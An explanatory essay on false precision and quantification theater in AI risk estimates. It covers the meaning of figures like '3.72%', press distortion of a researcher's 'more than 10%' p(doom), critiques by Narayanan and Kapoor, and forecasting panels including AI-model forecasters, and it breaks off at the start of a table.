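# False Precision and Quantification Theater in AI Risk Assessment

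## Precision, accuracy and what an AI risk number reports

AI risk assessment estimates how likely AI systems are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The results are often numbers, such as the probability of a catastrophe, a severity score or a sum of expected losses. Companies, regulators and campaigners use these numbers to argue about which systems to release and what rules to write, and some assessors now expect them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the safety policies that AI developers publish, gives marks to developers that state the risk they will tolerate as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. One developer that had only said it intended to quantify risks scored 0% on that criterion. However, current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, according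 to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

Suppose a safety assessment puts the annual chance of a major AI-enabled attack at 3.72%. Figures like this are common, but a reader can conclude very little from one without knowing what counts as such an attack and what the estimate is based on.

### Reading the figure

The first step is to define the event, including what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled" and the unit over which the chance is measured. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on the unit, because the chance that one interaction causes harm may be tiny while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher. Similarly, if the annual chance of an attack stays at 3.72% and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack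 in a decade is about 32%, a figure that describes the same risk but will strike a reader differently.

3.72% is a point estimate, a single number given for an unknown quantity, without a range. A probability distribution would describe how likely each possible value of that quantity is. Two analysts could publish the same point estimate even if one thinks the yearly rate of such attacks lies anywhere between 0.5% and 12%, with an average of 3.72%, and the other is confident that it lies between 3.5% and 4%.

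Accuracy and precision have settled meanings in metrology, the science of measurement, and the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes its official vocabulary. JCGM's *2.13 measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value. Its *2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of repeated measurements of the same thing to each other, and adds that people sometimes misuse the word to mean accuracy. Accuracy is hard to apply to the attack figure, because the attack either happens within the year or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the chance beforehand was 3.72% or 15%. Precision is easier to examine, although in everyday speech a "precise" number is one with many digits. If five teams with the same evidence and instructions estimated 0.4%, 2%, 3.72%, 9% and 20%, the procedure would have low precision in JCGM's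 sense, however many decimals each team reported.

A single probability can hardly be right or wrong, so forecasters look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 1,000 events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 3.72%, about 37 will happen. Telling a true rate of 3.72% from one of 3.5% with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly 30,000 forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a record close to that size for major AI-enabled attacks.

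Forecasters also have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate how often an event happens. For the attack figure, it could be all cyberattacks on hospitals, all terrorist plots, or the early years of other technologies with military uses, and each would suggest a different starting point. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe an old dispute between sceptics, who deny that a unique event can have a probability, and others, who reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on how one defines the class. Critics of AI extinction forecasts, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, take the sceptical side for that event.

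### Where the number comes from

A figure of 3.72% could be a counted frequency. If attackers hit 16 of a country's 430 hospitals last year, the rate is 3.72%. Even this number has more digits than the data support, because a standard 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6%. It also describes the risk to a single hospital rather than to the whole country, and it applies to next year only if attackers and defenders behave much as they did last year.

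An AI risk number could instead be the output of a tested model. An analyst represents attackers, targets and defences in a set of equations, then checks the predictions against attacks that were not used to build the model. A good record on these checks gives some reason to trust the next prediction. Without them, the output only reflects the builder's assumptions. Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a model's inputs at random many times to show the spread of its output, does not change this, because the builder also chose the ranges for those inputs.

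Finally, the figure could be a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not frequency data exist. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) advises reading such a number as the assessor's belief given what they know. It treats the strength of that knowledge as separate information that people outside the assessment team need to decide whether to act or gather more data.

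A probability written as "3.72%" looks the same whether someone calculated, counted or guessed it, and the same arithmetic applies in each case. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) separated probabilities that can be calculated from general principles, as with dice, from those that can only be found by counting cases, as in fire insurance. He set both apart from estimates, for which there is no valid basis for grouping cases. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The situation is too unusual for statistics to settle, yet the manufacturer forms an opinion and has some degree of confidence in it. Knight wrote that this confidence "has the same form as a probability judgment", since it too is a fraction. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. He also conceded that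 the difference is one of degree, and that tabulating how often a person's estimates turn out right in effect converts them into the counted kind.

Advanced AI may pose a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty, which concerns events that one can list but cannot assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), analysts cannot even complete the list. It draws a contrast with drug regulation, where everyone knows what liver damage looks like and the open question is how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has a similar description of a major AI-enabled attack, so a probability for the whole category includes attacks that no one has thought of. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood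 and cost of each. This would produce a distribution of losses whose inputs others could inspect.

### False precision and quantification theater

False precision means stating a number more finely than the evidence supports. If the evidence cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, then the ".72" in an estimate of 3.72% is false precision, and arguably the "3" is too. Quantification theater means producing a risk number mainly to look rigorous, when it neither informs the decision nor shows readers the judgment behind it. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A consultant who supplies "about 5%" to a client who has already decided is engaged in quantification theater, even though the number is round. A careful analyst may report a falsely precise number simply because they forgot to round it.

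False precision and quantification theater are different from plain error and from lying. An analyst who misplaces a decimal point and publishes 3.72% instead of 37.2% has made an error that anyone with the spreadsheet can find. An analyst who believes the risk is, say, 20% but publishes 3.72% is lying. False precision and quantification theater are harder to distinguish from an honest subjective probability, which the analyst openly presents as a judgment.

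Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that analysts should not round an estimate to show that it is uncertain. Rounding a 12% chance of famine to 10% introduces an error of one sixth into every later calculation, and a word like "roughly" signals uncertainty without showing how much. Lewis would keep the 12% and add its resilience, meaning how far the estimate would probably move with, for example, five more hours of work. On this view, "3.72%, but another week's study could take me to 1% or 10%" is an honest statement. The advice seems right for someone in the middle of a calculation, but it is riskier in a published summary, where the caveat is easily lost.

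Motives are hard to establish from outside, so a more practical way to test for theater is to look at how the number is used. One test is whether a different result would have changed the decision. Suppose a company publishes the 3.72% figure when it releases a new model. If it would have released the model whether the figure was 0.4% or 20%, the figure had no part in the choice. If the company had committed in advance to delay any release above 5%, the figure mattered a great deal. A threshold written down beforehand is the best evidence an outsider is likely to get that the number affected the decision.

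The other test is whether a reader can recover the judgments that produced the number. To do so, the reader needs the definition of the event, the inputs, the names or at least the expertise of the people who chose them, and the way the inputs were combined. A confidential estimate that stops a release fails this test but passes the one about the decision, so it can be criticized as opaque, but it is not theater. A published model that changes no decision can still be useful if critics can examine its parts. Theater in the full sense fails both tests, though it can still provide mechanical objectivity, the authority gained by following fixed rules and numbers instead of personal judgment.

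### How a number misleads

Multiplying guesses is probably the easiest way to arrive at a figure like 3.72%. Suppose an analyst guesses a 62% chance that some group attempts an AI-assisted attack in a given year, a 30% chance that the AI gives the group the help it needs, and a 20% chance that an attempt with such help causes major damage. The product is

0.62 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0372.

The decimals come from multiplying the guesses and add no information about attackers. If every guess is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true product is 12.6%, and if every guess is too high by the same factor, it is 1.1%. Errors that look tolerable in any one step can therefore produce a more than elevenfold range in the result.

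Precision also affects readers. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that readers may take numerical precision as a sign of expertise, unless the precision seems unwarranted. In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers choosing whom to trust clearly preferred advisers who gave more precise answers. They were responding to apparent confidence, which does not guarantee knowledge. Precise figures are also stronger anchors, so people who start from one adjust less when forming their own estimate. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records a successful 2023 replication of this finding. These are general results about advice and estimation, but it is a reasonable inference that "3.72%" influences a reader of a safety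 report more than "a few percent" would.

An estimate can also lose its caveats as people repeat it. An analyst might write "3.72%, low confidence, assuming no new safeguards". A summary might then include only the number and the assumption, a news story only the number, and a speech only "experts say nearly 4%". This change in a claim's meaning as it is repeated from source to source, usually because its caveats are lost, is called citation drift, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

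Choosing a number to fit a conclusion is more deliberate. Modest changes to the three guesses above give results from 1.1% to 12.6%, so a company that opposes a rule can quote the bottom of the range and a campaigner can quote the top. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes a respectable version of this, in which an assessor who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation may use the lower confidence bound of a harm's probability, knowing that this tends to underestimate the risk. That policy can be defensible, but the published figure then reflects the policy as well as the evidence.

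### The case for numbers over words

The obvious alternative is to call a major attack "unlikely", but intelligence agencies' long experience with such language is mostly discouraging. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 US intelligence estimate, which he helped write, that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official who asked him about it had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

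Kent's solution was a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases, with "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. He had begun with eleven grades of likelihood but cut them to five because the evidence could not justify finer distinctions. One colleague still accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Vagueness could do serious harm, however. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) retells the story of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave about a 30% chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

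Numerical forecasts can also be scored for accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. A forecast of 3.72% scores about 0.001 if no attack comes and about 0.93 if one does, while "unlikely" can't be scored until someone converts it to a number. Friedman and colleagues used this score on 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used words, and measured how much accuracy was lost. With three bands, equivalent to low, moderate and high confidence, scores became 11.8% worse on average. With the seven official phrases that US intelligence analysts now use, the average loss was only 0.7%, though it was 6.1% for the best forecasters.

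The result supports using numbers, within limits. For most people, a vocabulary of seven phrases with fixed numerical meanings works almost as well as numbers if readers interpret the phrases as intended. Kent's colleagues failed to do so even among themselves. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so the study does not justify the precision of the ".72".

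Another objection is that numbers narrow the discussion. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, warns of the "false certainty of quantification" and argues that AI governance should rely more on qualitative judgment and public dialogue, because the choice of method determines which harms and which experts count. This is a strong objection to the word "major" in the attack figure, since a probability can't settle how much harm is major, or to whom. It is a weaker reason to leave the likelihood vague, because people can debate what matters and still say how probable they think it is.

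The larger gap in the evidence is that it comes from short-range forecasts. The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed, and every question had an answer that someone could check. Estimates of annual attack risk might build up a comparable record over many years. Estimates of a catastrophe several decades away cannot be scored in time to guide anyone, so the argument from scoring mostly doesn't apply to them. Kent's argument still applies, because two analysts who say 3% and 30% can see that they disagree, which they might never discover if both wrote "unlikely".

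## One researcher's "more than 10%" and how the public read it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and summarized them as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", using Coxon's deadline rather than Hubinger's.

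People in the field informally call a number like this a p(doom), meaning someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who quote one mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hubinger specified that he meant the death of all humans. He did not describe how it would happen, according to GDN Online, and he called the risk from present models low.

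### How the press carried it

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Politicians reacted quickly. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, wrote to the British prime minister that Wednesday to ask for a multinational treaty on AI and cited Hubinger's comments, according to a Sky News report on the website of the radio station Gaydio.

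Most outlets copied the number correctly. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped it from the headline and added "without proper safeguards" in the first sentence, a condition that Hubinger's post doesn't contain. The condition changes what the number means, because an unconditional forecast already accounts for the safeguards people are likely to build, while a forecast without safeguards assumes they build none.

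The coverage was less faithful to the words "I personally think". In both headlines the researcher "says" that the chance exists. Slashdot, passing on a BBC report, used "believes" in its title, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), and jokingly filed the story under "shared personal beliefs".

The time limit also changed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later called it a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The date probably came from Coxon's "end of the decade", which had already become 2030 in the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. If a 10% risk over those ten years is spread at a constant yearly rate, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030.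 If the risk by the end of 2030 were 10%, the same yearly rate would give about 22% over the decade. Shendruk therefore more than doubled the risk in the claim she set out to debunk.

### Four replies

Shendruk complained that nobody had measured or calculated anything. She called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", supported only by the speaker's reputation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, made a similar point by comparing AI extinction with Covid. Epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while forecasters of AI extinction have no equivalent. Gold accepted that private probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but wanted researchers to warn the public without giving a number.

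Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, objected to the warning as well as the number. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, argued that the public has to trust experts in fields it cannot follow, so experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He recalled a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends announced a fake virus in a crowded computer lab. Students lost work in the panic, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they owned up. (Cantrill also credited the 10% to Coxon, with Hubinger agreeing, though it was Hubinger who gave the figure.)

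Gold's remedy would bring back the vagueness of Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". If Hubinger had written that AI "may well" kill everyone, readers would have been just as alarmed and would not have known how likely he thought it was. Cantrill's position is more consistent, since he wants strong evidence for the claim however it is worded.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford asks what such a forecast is for. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. A p(doom) has the same weakness, because a government can't use it to work out which path to catastrophe to block.

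### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The case against such figures was already two years old. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the political premise that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which should not rely on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A probability used in policy therefore needs a justification that could persuade a sceptic. They think the only candidates are past frequencies, a reliable theory, and the forecaster's own judgment.

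Estimating a risk from past frequencies requires a set of similar cases, called a reference class. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

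The claim that no reference class exists is too strong. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, assembled several. One is the arrival of newly capable species, for which one measure is the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats. He combined the classes into a weighted average and lowered the weight of some by intuition. His estimate therefore still depends on personal judgment, but a critic can at least see that judgment in the choice of classes and their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there is never a clearly correct class and that AI differs from car accidents only by degree. The weaker premise that people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which class to use is enough for their argument.

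Their second candidate, a reliable theory, does work for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI, where the unknowns concern technology and governance.

This premise is stronger. The closest equivalent to the asteroid method may be the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Harford describes in which AI forecasters predict losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and check those forecasts. But a large asteroid is much like a small one with more energy, whereas nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would resemble a small AI accident. Cantrill, an optimist, argues that intelligence alone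 cannot act on the physical world, that robots are not advancing fast enough to support these extinction fears, and that AI has only the physical power people give it. Those are reasons for a lower number, but no one has tested them as a theory of extinction either.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. A forecaster who cannot show a method might still point to a good track record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Track records are also nearly useless for detecting exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who differs only in never going below 1%. Telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are in fact exaggerated, because people who expect AI to transform the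 world are more likely to work on it, and because a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it involves a choice about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, in their view, people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else would ask the companies to justify theirs. Insiders' estimates may also deserve more weight because, as Axios pointed out, insiders see models that the public has not seen.

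The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts in research or private decisions, and they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. But they also state that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader reasonably asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. They had left the supporting argument for a later essay.

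### The Bayesian reply

On the Bayesian view, Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, so he could state it without data on past extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree. They refer readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events and say they object only to using these particular estimates in policy.

A Bayesian can answer that policy uses a probability anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost $200 billion and remove a tenth of the extinction risk, and suppose a government values avoiding extinction at $8,000 trillion, or roughly $1 million per living person. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when

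*p* × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion > $200 billion,

that is, when *p* is above 0.025%. A government that reasons this way and rejects the rule is acting as if *p* were lower, even if no official ever writes a number down. Declining to state a probability leaves an implicit one in place, where nobody can dispute it.

The reply shows that a number is hard to avoid, but not that anyone can estimate it. In the example, the decision depends on whether the true number is above or below 0.025%, and no evidence comes close to settling that. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust cost-benefit calculations with stakes this large because even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures. A government might also reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would work or that the state has any right to impose it.

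Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay includes a disagreement that nobody would have noticed without a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%.

### What listeners assume

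The Bayesian reply is right about what Hubinger meant, but it explains less about how the public understood it. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) addresses that question. Most everyday probabilities, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure. When an expert states a probability about their own field, listeners assume that it does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere.

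The coverage in September fits this account. Tom's Hardware ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* with a subheading that put the figure just below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, as if the two were the same kind of number. Axios wrote that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Aviation has a long accident record, so a passenger would be right to treat that statement as a finding.

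Valentine considers four other ways a researcher could answer. The researcher can explain that no good models exist, that colleagues disagree, and that the number is a forced guess, but people who quote the answer usually leave the explanation out. A phrase such as "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate. Quoting the median of a survey is accurate but doesn't give the researcher's own view, and refusing to give a number conveys very little.

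Giving the full explanation seems best wherever the speaker has room for it. *Will AI end everything*, a 2023 talk, reaches a number, but most of it explains what goes into the estimate. The most common feedback was that listeners felt able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring. Hubinger's post gave readers only his job and his confidence to go on. But he openly presented the figure as a personal belief, not as the result of an analysis, so the post wasn't quantification theater.

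### What each digit would need

A number has spurious authority when people credit it to a method or body of knowledge that does not exist. This is a separate fault from false precision. "More than 10%" may have spurious authority, but it is hardly too precise, since it is a round lower limit that both 11% and 90% would satisfy.

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy is widely quoted as putting his p(doom) at 99.999999%. Axios gave it as 99.99%. The two figures look almost the same, but the first implies a one in 100 million chance of survival and the second a one in 10,000 chance. An error in the press can therefore change the chance of survival by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

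Researchers have only one civilisation to observe, and its outcome is still unknown. Even if they could observe many that had built advanced AI and count how many died out within a decade, each extra digit in their estimate would require a hundred times as many cases, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the true rate was near 10%, they would need about 140 civilisations to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. They would need about 14,000 to justify writing 10% instead of 9% or 11%, and about 1.4 million to justify 10.0%. Supporting Yampolskiy's figure would take about 300 million civilisations, all of them extinct.

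Someone who reads the figure as pure belief doesn't need to count anything, but still needs a lot of evidence to justify a figure that high. A person who starts at even odds would need about 27 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it is not, to reach 99.999999%. The possibility that the argument for doom is flawed also limits how high the figure can go. If there is one chance in 1,000 that it is flawed, and one in ten of surviving if it is, the chance of survival is at least one in 10,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, argues that any risk estimate has to allow for errors of this kind.

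Hubinger's figure needs much less support, but it does rule out estimates of 10% or less. According to Harford, the AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Extinction would be one such outcome, so the forecasters and Hubinger cannot both be right. The disagreement is easy to see because both sides gave numbers, however rough.

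### Experiments on readers

Psychologists have studied how people respond to precise numbers, mostly in settings far from AI. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) found that people take precision for confidence and prefer precise advisers. They first had volunteers judge how confident other people were from their answers to factual questions, some precise ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"). They then paid 163 people to guess the prices of items and to choose advisers for later rounds from an audience that had suggested prices like $63 or $60, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

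Mason, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, tested how precise numbers anchor negotiations. In four studies, people who received a round first offer made counteroffers further from it than people who received a precise one. A fifth study found the same in a live exchange between negotiators. Knowing about the tactic may not protect anyone, since *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* reports three further studies in which awareness did not reduce the effect.

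Nearly all of the 49 studies that showed an advantage for precise offers used amateurs, according to Program on Negotiation's *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account*. Professionals working in their own field can take too many digits as a sign of incompetence. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe earlier experiments in which precision stopped influencing people once they had reason to question the speaker's expertise or honesty. Almost everyone is an amateur on extinction, so Yampolskiy's nines might impress people who trust him but not those who don't. Hubinger's round "more than 10%" should gain little from the precision effect, and its influence more likely came from his position at Anthropic.

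Two other papers are more encouraging about numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information. But when respondents had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Those experiments used facts such as unemployment, for which statisticians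 can calculate a range. A range around a p(doom) would also be a judgment, and readers might mistake it for a margin of error.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of this with AI risk figures. A researcher could test it cheaply by showing some readers "more than 10%", others "10.4%" and others Valentine's full explanation, then asking each group where they think the number came from.

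## Forecasting panels and their decimals

Hubinger's "more than 10%" was one person's rough estimate. Panels of forecasters publish more precise numbers, such as a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions.

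### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

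Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Paying for the second kind of prediction has worked in some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. But it assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and therefore to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to guess other people's forecasts is to start from the last published median. A repeat of the tournament could therefore produce a median near 0.38% even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

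The medians also leave out a wide spread of answers. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. A quarter of the superforecasters answered 1% or above, while another quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. The second digit of 0.38% is doubtful even as a description of what superforecasters think. One reader of the announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% interval around their median for extinction from all causes was twice the lower end. That interval accounts only for how the median might have varied with a different set of superforecasters, and leaves out each person's own uncertainty.

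The wording of the question may matter far more than the second digit. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had firm views. That is plausible, but even a thousandfold drop would turn 0.38% into about 0.0004%.

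Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Recruitment may also have contributed, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement said that half of the experts dropped out.

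The institute then tried a smaller group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical side 0.12%, so an average would represent neither view. Hickman (2024), who had worked at the institute, writes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that much of the gap came from different views of how the world works.

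### Scoring the early answers

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, however, and they were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

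The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. People who did well on the early questions did not tend toward higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the results give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38% or the reverse. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress doesn't necessarily mean that they also underestimate the danger, because someone can misjudge how fast a technology improves and still be right about whether it will kill people.

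The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which separates the speed of AI progress from its danger. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2050 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%, a proportionally wider gap. Much of what looks like disagreement about danger could therefore be disagreement about the pace of progress, which people can observe year by year.

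None of these numbers is comparable to the 0.38%, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. Looser definitions produce much higher figures. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

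### A condition that had already come true

The institute asked a more concrete question about biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to about 0.4% when they also assumed that governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers put strong safeguards on their models.

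Most of the experts did not expect a model to reach that standard before 2030. By the time the study came out in July 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3, released that April, already met it.

A reader could conclude that the real forecast was now 1.5%. This is a fair use of a conditional estimate, and the reader could not have drawn such a conclusion from "AI makes epidemics more likely". But an expert who pictured a model passing the test in 2035 may also have pictured ten more years of progress in other tools, or wide access to such models, and an early pass meets the written condition without those changes. The experts' mistake about the date also suggests that they did not know the technology well, which is a reason to doubt the fivefold increase too. The study supports the claim that informed people expected this capability to matter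 and thought safeguards could offset most of the added risk, but it is weaker evidence for choosing 1.5% over, say, 1%.

### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute handed the forecasting to AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. At launch AIRO used four models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, selected for their scores on an index of general capability. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four models' forecasts and updates weekly.

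AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, so its figures are roughly comparable with LEAP's.

| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
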